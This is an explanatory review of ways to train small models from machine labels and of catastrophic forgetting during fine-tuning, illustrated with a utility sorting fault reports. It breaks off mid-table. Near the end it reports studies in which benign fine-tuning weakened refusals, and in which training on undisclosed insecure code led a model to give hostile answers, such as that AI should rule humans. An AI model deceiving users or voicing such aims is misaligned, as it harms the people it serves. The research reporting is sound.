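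Labelling errors do more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Suppose the labeller mislabels 20% of burst-main reports. If the mistakes are random, "burst main" is still the most common label for such reports, and the small model can learn it. If the labeller instead assigns "low pressure" whenever a customer with a burst main mentions a weak shower, the small model learns the same mistake.

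Keeping two candidate labels for each text can help a small model learn despite random labelling errors. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that the small model can then be right whenever the correct label is more common than each wrong one. With only one label per text, the correct label must be more common by a larger margin.

Filtering helps only if it finds the incorrect labels. Lu and Smith ranked the labels by entropy, a measure of the labeller's uncertainty, and replaced the most uncertain with human labels. With this filter, RoBERTa did slightly worse on three of the four tasks than without it. They then had the labeller label the same texts again with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answers changed. This closed 68 to 84% of the gap to human labels on the three harder tasks (last column of the table).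 Since both filters need human labels, they mainly help decide which reports an engineer should sort.

*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026), which trained small models to estimate where people in pictures are looking, also found that confidence was a poor guide to errors. Replacing the least confident machine labels with human ones was never significantly better than replacing labels at random. However, the average error of a set of labels predicted the error of the model trained on it, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The utility could therefore compare several labellers on its 200 hand-sorted reports before training a model.

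It should use the same reports to test the trained model. In the gaze experiment, two models looked better than one trained on human labels, with errors of 0.17 against 0.21, when they were scored against their own labellers' answers. When they were scored against human labels, their errors were 0.30 and 0.33.

A small model can learn a lot from labels made by a larger one. Training can average out random mistakes in those labels, but the small model can't otherwise learn anything about the task that the larger model hadn't learned.

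### Labels chosen to agree with each other

A pretrained model can also label data for its own training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. It scores a labelled dataset $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

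The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could score well by giving every example the same label. The utility could turn each report into twelve claims, such as "this report describes a burst main", and require exactly one of them to be true.

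The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example, give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and resolve any contradictions.
3. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
4. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier examples to correct them, and finally fine-tune the model on the labels.

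Wen and colleagues used pretrained Llama models and about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Task | Human or benchmark labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

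ICM beat human labels only on the third task. On that task, each human training label came from one crowd worker, while each test label was the majority view of four people.

The researchers also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of replies. On average it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the study, Anthropic reported that an ICM-trained assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons with a human-supervised one. The stronger model seems to have gained more from good human labels than the weaker one did.

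ICM adds no information about the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems suggested that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. Such methods favour the behaviour with the shortest description according to the pretrained model, so they give good results when that behaviour is also correct.

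Wen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ based on the speed of the search, without validation labels. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found a possible label leak in the test of true and false answers. Its consistency rule reflected which answers to a question shared a correct label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of others. The leak may not matter much, since accuracy on this test fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

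Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods came close to ICM. On the maths solutions and the chat replies, taking the model's zero-shot labels, removing contradictions and fine-tuning on the rest worked almost as well. With more than ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 further points, while the label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing or fell to around 50 to 55%.

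When ICM itself was run on the chat replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Detecting the peak in order to stop there would have required correct labels.

The standard tests may also be unusually easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related label-free methods, though not ICM, under three harder conditions:

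- **A more noticeable feature.** When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **Rare categories.** When 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method had an AUC above 0.75 for separating malicious commands from safe ones.
- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

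The utility's reports could have all three problems, because some customers are angry, some faults are rare and some reports leave out the relevant fact. A label-free method might then sort the reports by tone, and the utility would notice only by comparing the results with the hand-sorted reports.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and normally needs correct answers to decide which ones. Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correct answer with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards the responses that agree with it. The method repeats the vote as the model changes.

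They trained models on the questions of each test without the answers. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

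The Llama results are a safer guide than the Qwen results. Wen and colleagues point out that even random rewards improve Qwen models on such benchmarks, probably because the questions leaked into their pretraining data. Some of the gain may also have come from more concise answers. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, a smaller Qwen model's responses, which were limited to 3,072 tokens, shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624.

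Voting can work even when the majority is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a share $m$ of the responses give the wrong majority answer and a share $c$ give the correct one. Training wrongly rewards the first group and wrongly withholds a reward from the second, but correctly withholds it from everyone else, so

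$$\text{reward accuracy}=1-m-c$$

In competition mathematics, wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. With $m=0.17$ and $c=0.05$, 78% of the rewards are still right. A sorting task has few possible answers, and wrong responses tend to give the same one. If 60% of the responses are "low pressure" and 30% are the correct answer, "burst main", only 10% of the rewards are right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what happens when such training continues. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its previous version, the best possible update gives

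$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, a wrong answer that starts at 40% reaches 95.5% after five updates, while a correct answer that starts at 30% falls to 2.2%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The method therefore makes the model's most common answer more common and adds no information.

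When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, then collapsed. Even with the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. The reward kept rising throughout, so a team without labels would have seen only improvement. He et al. propose using the time of collapse to compare models without labels, but they define collapse by reward accuracy, which they calculate from the correct answers.

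Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy fell with 512 or more. The researchers also trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers but still improved on other mathematics tests. That improvement would be of little help to the utility, which needs correct labels for the reports it trains on.

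Later methods try to catch wrong majority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong. It would still accept a wrong answer if agreement on it were strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can add information the model lacks. A fault category cannot be checked with a calculator, but it might be checked against the utility's repair records if crews write down what they found.

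### Unlabelled examples in the prompt

Unlabelled data can also help without any training. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied many-shot in-context learning, which fills long prompts with hundreds of examples. In one variant, the prompt listed questions without answers. In another, it contained solutions written by the model, but the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer, so this variant still needed labels.

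Theory suggests that unlabelled inputs can help because a model can learn from them how the inputs fall into groups, and a few labels can then be enough to name the groups. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) analysed prompts in which only some examples have labels, and found that deeper transformers can come close to the best possible classifier. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, also proved that unlabelled inputs can help, and in their experiments adding them beat an ordinary few-shot prompt. Unlabelled reports would help the utility most if reports in the same category resembled each other.

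The model can also label the extra examples. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) started with 16 correctly labelled examples, used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to label many more, and added the confidently labelled ones to the prompt. Across 16 datasets, these longer prompts consistently did better than the 16 examples alone.

Part of the benefit of examples doesn't depend on correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave a pretrained Llama model four maths solutions with random labels, its accuracy at judging other solutions rose by about 10 percentage points over zero-shot prompting, to about 61%. Correct labels raised it to about 68%. The model had no chat training, so the examples probably helped by showing it what kind of answer to give. A current chat model would gain less from this because it already follows instructions.

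The utility could try the method with the 40 reports its engineer sorted in an afternoon and several hundred that the model has labelled. If accuracy on the 200 check reports does not improve, the utility can delete the reports the model labelled.

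## Laboratory training sequences: what is lost when a model learns something new

All the training methods above change weights that the model also uses for other tasks. To measure how much this harms performance on those tasks, researchers train a model on one task and test it, then train it on a second task and test it on the first again. Because they test the same model before and after, they can attribute the loss to the second round of training.

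### A small network that forgot its sums

McCloskey and Cohen ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1989. They taught a small neural network the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. When it answered all of them correctly, they switched to the 17 sums that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to 0% by the fifteenth trial.

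McCloskey and Cohen tried a larger network, different learning rates, longer training on the first set and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes solved the problem. The problem did not occur when the network learned both sets at the same time.

People forget more gradually than neural networks. In a 1959 psychology experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. The amount of new training that made people forget half of their old answers made the network forget almost all of its own.

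Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found that networks quickly forgot things they had learned well. Nor did his networks get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more.

### Why shared weights cause forgetting

French attributes the forgetting to the network using the same weights for everything it has learned. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it learned from one example to similar ones, but a correction for one example also changes the answers to others. The more two examples overlap in the network's internal representation, the more they interfere.

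A model with three weights is enough to show this. The first input is 1 if the sum starts with 1, the second is 1 if the other number is 1, and the third is 1 if the other number is 2. Inputs are otherwise 0, so 1 + 1 becomes $x_A=(1,1,0)$ and 1 + 2 becomes $x_B=(1,0,1)$. The model's answer is $w^\top x$, and all weights start at zero.

Training on 1 + 1 = 2 gives $w=(1,1,0)$. The model now answers 1 to the sum 1 + 2, which is too low by 2. Training on that sum alone divides the correction equally between the two weights it uses and gives $w=(2,1,1)$. The new answer is 3, as it should be, but the answer to 1 + 1 is now also 3. In general, fully correcting an error $e$ on example $B$ changes the answer to example $A$ by

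$$e\,\frac{x_A^\top x_B}{\|x_B\|^2}$$

which is $2\times\tfrac12=1$ here. If the two inputs had nothing in common, the numerator would be zero and the old answer would not change.

The model answers both sums correctly with the weights $(1,1,2)$, so it has enough capacity for both. Training on the second sum alone does not find these weights, because the new data do not penalise a wrong answer to the first.

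Many early remedies therefore tried to reduce overlap, for example by making only a few units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting, but according to French, such networks generalised less well to unseen examples. Another remedy was rehearsal, now usually called replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. When the old examples were no longer available, Robins (1995) fed random inputs into the trained network, recorded its outputs and used these input-output pairs as substitutes. They worked less well than the real examples but still reduced forgetting considerably.

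### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed protecting each weight according to its importance for the old task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), starts from Bayes' rule. If $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$ are the data for the old and new tasks, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B)=\log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A)-\log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$$

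The old data appear only in the middle term, which gives the probability of the weights $\theta$ after the first task. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value $a_i$ that the weight had after the first task. Training on the new task then minimises

$$L_B(\theta)+\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-a_i)^2$$

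Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which measures how strongly the model's output on the old task responds to a small change in that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and it pulls hardest on the weights that are most important for the old task.

In the three-weight model, 1 + 1 uses the first two weights equally and does not use the third, so $F=(1,1,0)$. The next table compares the results of different ways of learning 1 + 2, with half the squared error as the loss.

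| Training on 1 + 2 | Final weights | Answer to 1 + 1 | Answer to 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Same penalty on every weight, $\lambda=2$ | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| EWC | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 |

EWC can freely change the third weight, so it can learn the new sum without affecting the old one. The equal penalty makes both answers inaccurate. EWC would also have to trade accuracy on one sum for accuracy on the other if the new sum used only weights that the old one needed.

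Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier orders. With the same penalty on every weight, it remembered the first order but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned many orders in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly. They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, with a score of 1 for each game played at human level or better. Ordinary training never brought the total above 1, while the version with EWC learned several games. That version also had a few separate parameters for each game and a component that identified the game being played, so the penalty was not its only protection against forgetting.

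EWC requires the old weights and an importance value for each of them. Computing these values takes a small number of examples from the old task. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 were enough for image classifiers. Once the values are computed, training needs no old data.

A foundation model's "old task" is everything it learned in pretraining, and developers usually do not publish the pretraining data. The utility could compute importance values from a few hundred past replies to customers, but this would protect only the weights that matter for such replies.

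Replay can also work better than EWC. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) cites an earlier test in which an image classifier learned five categories and then five others. The classifier lost close to 40% accuracy on the first five without protection, 20% with EWC and 5% with replay.

### Language models trained on five tasks in a row

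In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a longer sequence of tasks. The models learned to simplify text, reply with empathy, write questions, explain how two sentences relate and write headlines, always in that order. Each stage ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002 and used only that task's data. The researchers then tested abilities they had not trained. The table gives average scores for BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, before and after the whole sequence.

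| Parameters | General knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 48.3 → 45.0 | 42.7 → 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 56.2 → 47.0 | 48.3 → 31.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the average percentage by which scores fell over the sequence. For general knowledge, forgetting rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest. They concluded that larger models forgot more within this range of sizes.

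The scores support a weaker conclusion. The general-knowledge questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25% right. The smallest model started only 2 points above that, so its score had little room to fall. The largest model's score fell further because it started higher, but it was still the best in all three columns at the end. In reading comprehension, which also has four options, the largest model kept about a third of its lead over guessing, while the smallest kept about a fifth.

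Earlier training also affected how much a model lost. LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction tuning, fell from 41.4 to 27.6 in reading comprehension. Alpaca-7B, the same model after training on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 44.5 to 37.6. But varied instruction tuning did not protect BLOOMZ, which started well above BLOOM, the model it was built from, and ended only slightly above BLOOM. Adding 10,000 general instructions to the new training data reduced LLaMA's losses but did not eliminate them.

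Newer models can still lose a lot when fine-tuned. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained two models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Accuracy on new questions about these authors rose by about 30 points in both models. Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 9.4 on an instruction-following test. Llama-3-8B lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7 on instruction following. A team that tested only one of these abilities could have missed most of the damage. Penalising changes to all the weights equally reduced the average loss over four tests from 9.6 to 5.4 points in Qwen and from 9.0 to 6.4 in Llama, with almost no effect on what the models learned.

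### Do larger models forget more or less?

Ramasesh and colleagues, working mostly with image classifiers, found that larger models forget less, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. They pretrained the models on about 14 million images, then fine-tuned them on five categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, and then on five others. The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five categories, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. When the largest learned ten sets of categories in a row, it lost an average of 1.8%.

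Larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Among models trained from scratch, they forgot about as much as smaller ones. Ramasesh and colleagues stopped the first fine-tuning stage early in some pretrained models, so that these were no more accurate than the models trained from scratch, and found that they still forgot less. Part of the reason may be that pretraining reduces the kind of overlap French described. On a scale where 0 means no overlap, the internal representations of categories from the two tasks scored 0.47 in a pretrained network and 0.91 in the same network trained from scratch.

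Several differences in design help to explain the disagreement with Luo and colleagues:

| | Luo and colleagues | Ramasesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested for loss | General abilities that the models already had | A task learned by fine-tuning just before |
| Old and new tasks | Multiple-choice tests, then free writing | Usually two sets of categories from one dataset |
| Output layer | Shared by all tasks | Usually separate for each task |
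| Learning rate in later training | One | Several, to find the best balance between old and new |

The first difference is probably the most important. When Ramasesh and colleagues tested the pretraining task, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues measured, they found large losses in large models too. Their largest ResNet, an older type of image network, classified 44.6% of the pretraining images correctly. This fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs and to 0.3% after fine-tuning on house numbers. The smallest ResNet fell from 37.9% to 12.3% and 0.01%. The larger network lost more percentage points after the house numbers because it had started with higher accuracy. The largest vision transformer did much better, falling from 47.7% to 30.2%.

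Ramasesh and colleagues ran one test on language models with up to 8.6 billion parameters, training them on film reviews and then, for much longer, on Wikipedia. The larger models had better combined accuracy at predicting both kinds of text. This test again used a recently learned task. Neither study went beyond 9 billion parameters, so they do not show how much a far larger current model would forget.

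### Continued pretraining and the learning rate

Continued pretraining is also a training sequence, with far more data. Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of pretraining and then lower it to a small fraction of its peak. A model that continues training at this final rate learns slowly from new text. Raising the rate again speeds up learning but increases the model's loss on the old text.

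Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues studied this problem in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). Raising the learning rate again increased the loss even when the "new" text came from the same source as the old, so part of the damage comes from the larger steps themselves. Lowering the rate afterwards reversed some of the damage, and replay reversed much of the rest.

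The amount of replay needed depended on how different the new text was. When a model moved from one large English collection to another, 5% old text was enough. When it moved from English to German, the researchers used 25%. The old text replaced some of the new text, so replay did not lengthen training. With these shares, models with 405 million parameters performed almost as well as models trained from scratch on both collections together. So did a 10-billion-parameter model that moved between the English collections.

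These experiments used hundreds of billions of tokens, while the utility's reports contain a little over a million, so the replay shares may not carry over. The utility also could not usually replay the original data, because developers keep some or all of it private for most modern models, as Prashant and colleagues note. Similar public text is the obvious substitute.

### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

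Springer and colleagues call the decline they saw in OLMo-1B after longer pretraining "catastrophic overtraining", meaning that a model pretrained for longer performs better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. One possible explanation is that a model has limited capacity and must give up more to learn something new when it is already full. Rofin and colleagues instead point to the falling learning rate during pretraining, which increases the model's sharpness, or how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

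Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance from the best value by $1-\eta h$. Training is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $h$ must be below $2/\eta$. At a rate of 0.00003, the limit is about 67,000, and a weight with $h=20{,}000$ settles quickly because each step multiplies its distance by 0.4. If the rate then rises to 0.0003, the factor becomes −5, and each step makes the error five times larger. A model trained at a low rate can therefore settle in places that it would leave at a higher rate. This could also explain why raising the learning rate again in continued pretraining increases the loss on the old data. However, large language models are trained with more complicated methods, and nobody has proved that the same rule applies to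 them.

To estimate sharpness in real models, Rofin and colleagues added small random changes to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. The clearest evidence came from two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the damage from later fine-tuning at high learning rates jumped at the same point. If the amount of pretraining text were the cause, the damage should have grown throughout pretraining.

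This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the same model with and without the final decrease in learning rate. A falling rate also does not always make a model more fragile. Ramasesh and colleagues lowered the rate during pretraining too, and their image classifiers forgot less the longer pretraining lasted. However, they compared the best results over several fine-tuning rates, while the jump in SmolLM3 appeared at high rates.

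For the utility, the fine-tuning rate is the one it can control. Prashant and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much one training step can raise the loss on old tasks:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}+C_2\,\eta^2L_{\text{new}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the current loss on the new examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the model. The limit follows from the size of the gradient, which can be large when the model's predictions are far from the training answers. A large step can change many other answers as well. This risk is highest at the start of training, when the new material is least familiar.

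Their method makes the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}}$, so the rate starts low and rises as the model learns. Qwen3-4B learned as much about the invented authors as before, and its average score on the general tests, which had previously fallen by 9.6 points, no longer fell. Llama-3-8B's score fell by 1.2 points instead of 9.0. Keeping the learning rate small throughout also reduced forgetting, but the models learned much less about the invented authors.

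### Refusals and other trained conduct

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, follow instructions and avoid false statements. Later fine-tuning can weaken these behaviours even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that received a clearly harmful answer rose from under 1% before fine-tuning to about 16% after it in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 5.5% to about 32% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training on only helpful answers shifted the balance from refusing towards helping. Both models are old, so the figures do not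 predict how a current model would behave.

Truthfulness can also suffer. Prashant and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 13.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after it had learned about the invented authors.

Training on new tasks may also reduce bias. Luo and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype. The largest BLOOMZ model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 65.8% of pairs before training on the five tasks and in 60.6% afterwards. A score of 50% would mean no preference. The model may have become less biased or merely worse at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones, which would also move the score towards 50%.

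Narrow training can also produce new misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as a statement that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

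In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same code did not have this broad effect. This suggests that the model in the main experiment had learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users, and applied it elsewhere. This is different from losing refusals, and the model still declined many harmful requests.

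The utility's labelled fault reports are much more like the harmless data used by Qi and colleagues than the deceptive examples used by Betley and colleagues. If the fine-tuned model will also write to customers, the utility should check whether it still declines requests that it should, such as one for another customer's address, because sorting accuracy does not measure this.

### Why these sequences may exaggerate ordinary losses

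Laboratory sequences are good for identifying causes, because researchers can change the task order, the learning rate or the data while keeping everything else the same. They are less useful for predicting how much an ordinary project will lose, because researchers often choose conditions that make forgetting easy to see. Luo and colleagues chose tasks unlike those in BLOOMZ's earlier training and tested only the final checkpoint of each stage, without looking for an earlier checkpoint that had lost less. Ramasesh and colleagues used a long second stage in their language-model test to bring out forgetting.

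The early networks were an extreme case because they had no training before the experiment began. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a method that first trains a network on many items of the same type as those in the later sequence. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that such pretraining eliminated catastrophic interference when the items had a regular structure, because new items resembled ones the network had already learned. Language has this kind of structure. Foundation models therefore start with protection that the network trained on sums lacked, and released specialised models often show milder forgetting than models trained on laboratory sequences.

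Short sequences of related tasks also tend to do little harm. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Their best replay method raised the final MMLU scores by only 1.1 to 1.7 points over training without replay, so there was probably little forgetting to prevent. But in a sequence of eleven more varied tasks, even a simple form of replay raised one model's final accuracy in school mathematics from 52% to 64%.

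A team that keeps fine-tuning the same model as new data arrive could create such a long sequence. The utility can avoid this because its labelled reports take up little space. Whenever engineers sort more reports, it can go back to the original model and train it once on all the labelled reports together, which is how McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both sets of sums.

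## Experiments on output format, and the two-stage method built on them

A model that fails an old task after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to do it, or it may have learned to answer everything in the format of its training task. For example, when Bohnet and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to tag words, it began tagging the words in other instructions. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call the second problem format specialisation. They measured how quickly it develops and designed a training method to reduce it.

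"Format" here means whatever the texts of a task have in common, such as their language, length, punctuation or use of capitals. If the utility fine-tunes a model on sorted reports, every correct output is one of twelve short names. The model might then reply "burst main" to a customer who asks when the water will be back on.

### "True" or "False" for every question

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correct output was always "True" or "False". During training they also gave the model trivia questions, each with one solved example in the prompt.

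After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" even when the prompt asked for a translation from English to German. The learning rate was 0.001, the default for this family of models, and a full run of 1,000 steps went through the 2,490 RTE examples about 26 times.

### The shuffled-label test

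To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of the RTE data with the labels shuffled. The copy still shows that answers are "True" or "False", but not which answer belongs to which input. They computed the gradient $g$ on the real data and $g_{\text{format}}$ on the copy, using the same inputs, and compared their directions:

$$\cos(g,g_{\text{format}})=\frac{g^\top g_{\text{format}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{format}}\|}$$

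At step 0 the cosine was close to 1, so the first update was almost entirely about format. After 400 steps of training on the real labels, the cosine was about 0.2.

A simplified case with three possible outputs shows why this happens. Suppose the pretrained model gives "True" a probability of 1%, "False" 1% and everything else 98%. For each example, training pushes the model's output scores in the direction $e_y-\pi$, where $\pi$ lists the model's probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. The push is $(0.99,-0.01,-0.98)$ if the label is "True" and $(-0.01,0.99,-0.98)$ if it is "False". If the two labels are equally common, the average push is $(0.49,0.49,-0.98)$, and shuffling the labels does not change it.

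Once the model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 50% each, the two pushes are $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ and $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, which average to zero. The model can then learn only the connection between inputs and labels, which shuffling destroys.

### How ProMoT works

Wang and colleagues designed ProMoT ("prompt tuning with model tuning") to store the output format in a soft prompt, which the user can later remove. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights and $P$ a soft prompt of 100 vectors.

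1. **Train the prompt.** Freeze the model, put $P$ before every input and train only $P$, here for up to 5,000 steps:

$$P^\star=\arg\max_P\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid P,x)$$

2. **Train the model.** Freeze $P^\star$ and leave it attached. Then train all the model's weights, starting from $\theta_0$, for up to 1,000 steps:

$$\theta^\star=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid P^\star,x)$$

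3. **Use the model.** Attach $P^\star$ when the task has the same format as the training task, and remove it for everything else.

When the second stage begins, the prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False". In the three-output example, the average push towards the format is therefore already zero, so it should change the weights little. LP-FT also trains a small part first, but it keeps that part permanently.

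The soft prompt is not guaranteed to learn only the format. Wang and colleagues rely on its small size, which in practice kept it from learning the tasks as well as the full model could. The next table gives scores on the trained tasks, using BLEU (a measure of similarity to a reference translation) for English to French and accuracy in percent for the others.

| Training task | Soft prompt only | Full fine-tuning | ProMoT |
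|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 91.34 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| SNLI (similar to RTE) | 88.53 | 88.91 | 89.62 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple-choice science) | 73.60 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| English to French | 39.28 | 41.80 | 41.30 |

ProMoT learned the tasks about as well as full fine-tuning did. Its lead on RTE amounts to two of the 277 test examples.

### Effects on other tasks

The differences were much larger on tasks outside the training data. For the next table, every test prompt included one solved example but not the soft prompt. The scores are exact match for question answering, BLEU for translation, word-pair overlap with a reference (ROUGE-2) for summaries, and accuracy for the last two rows.

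| Test | Before training | RTE, full fine-tuning | RTE, ProMoT | English–French, full fine-tuning | English–French, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
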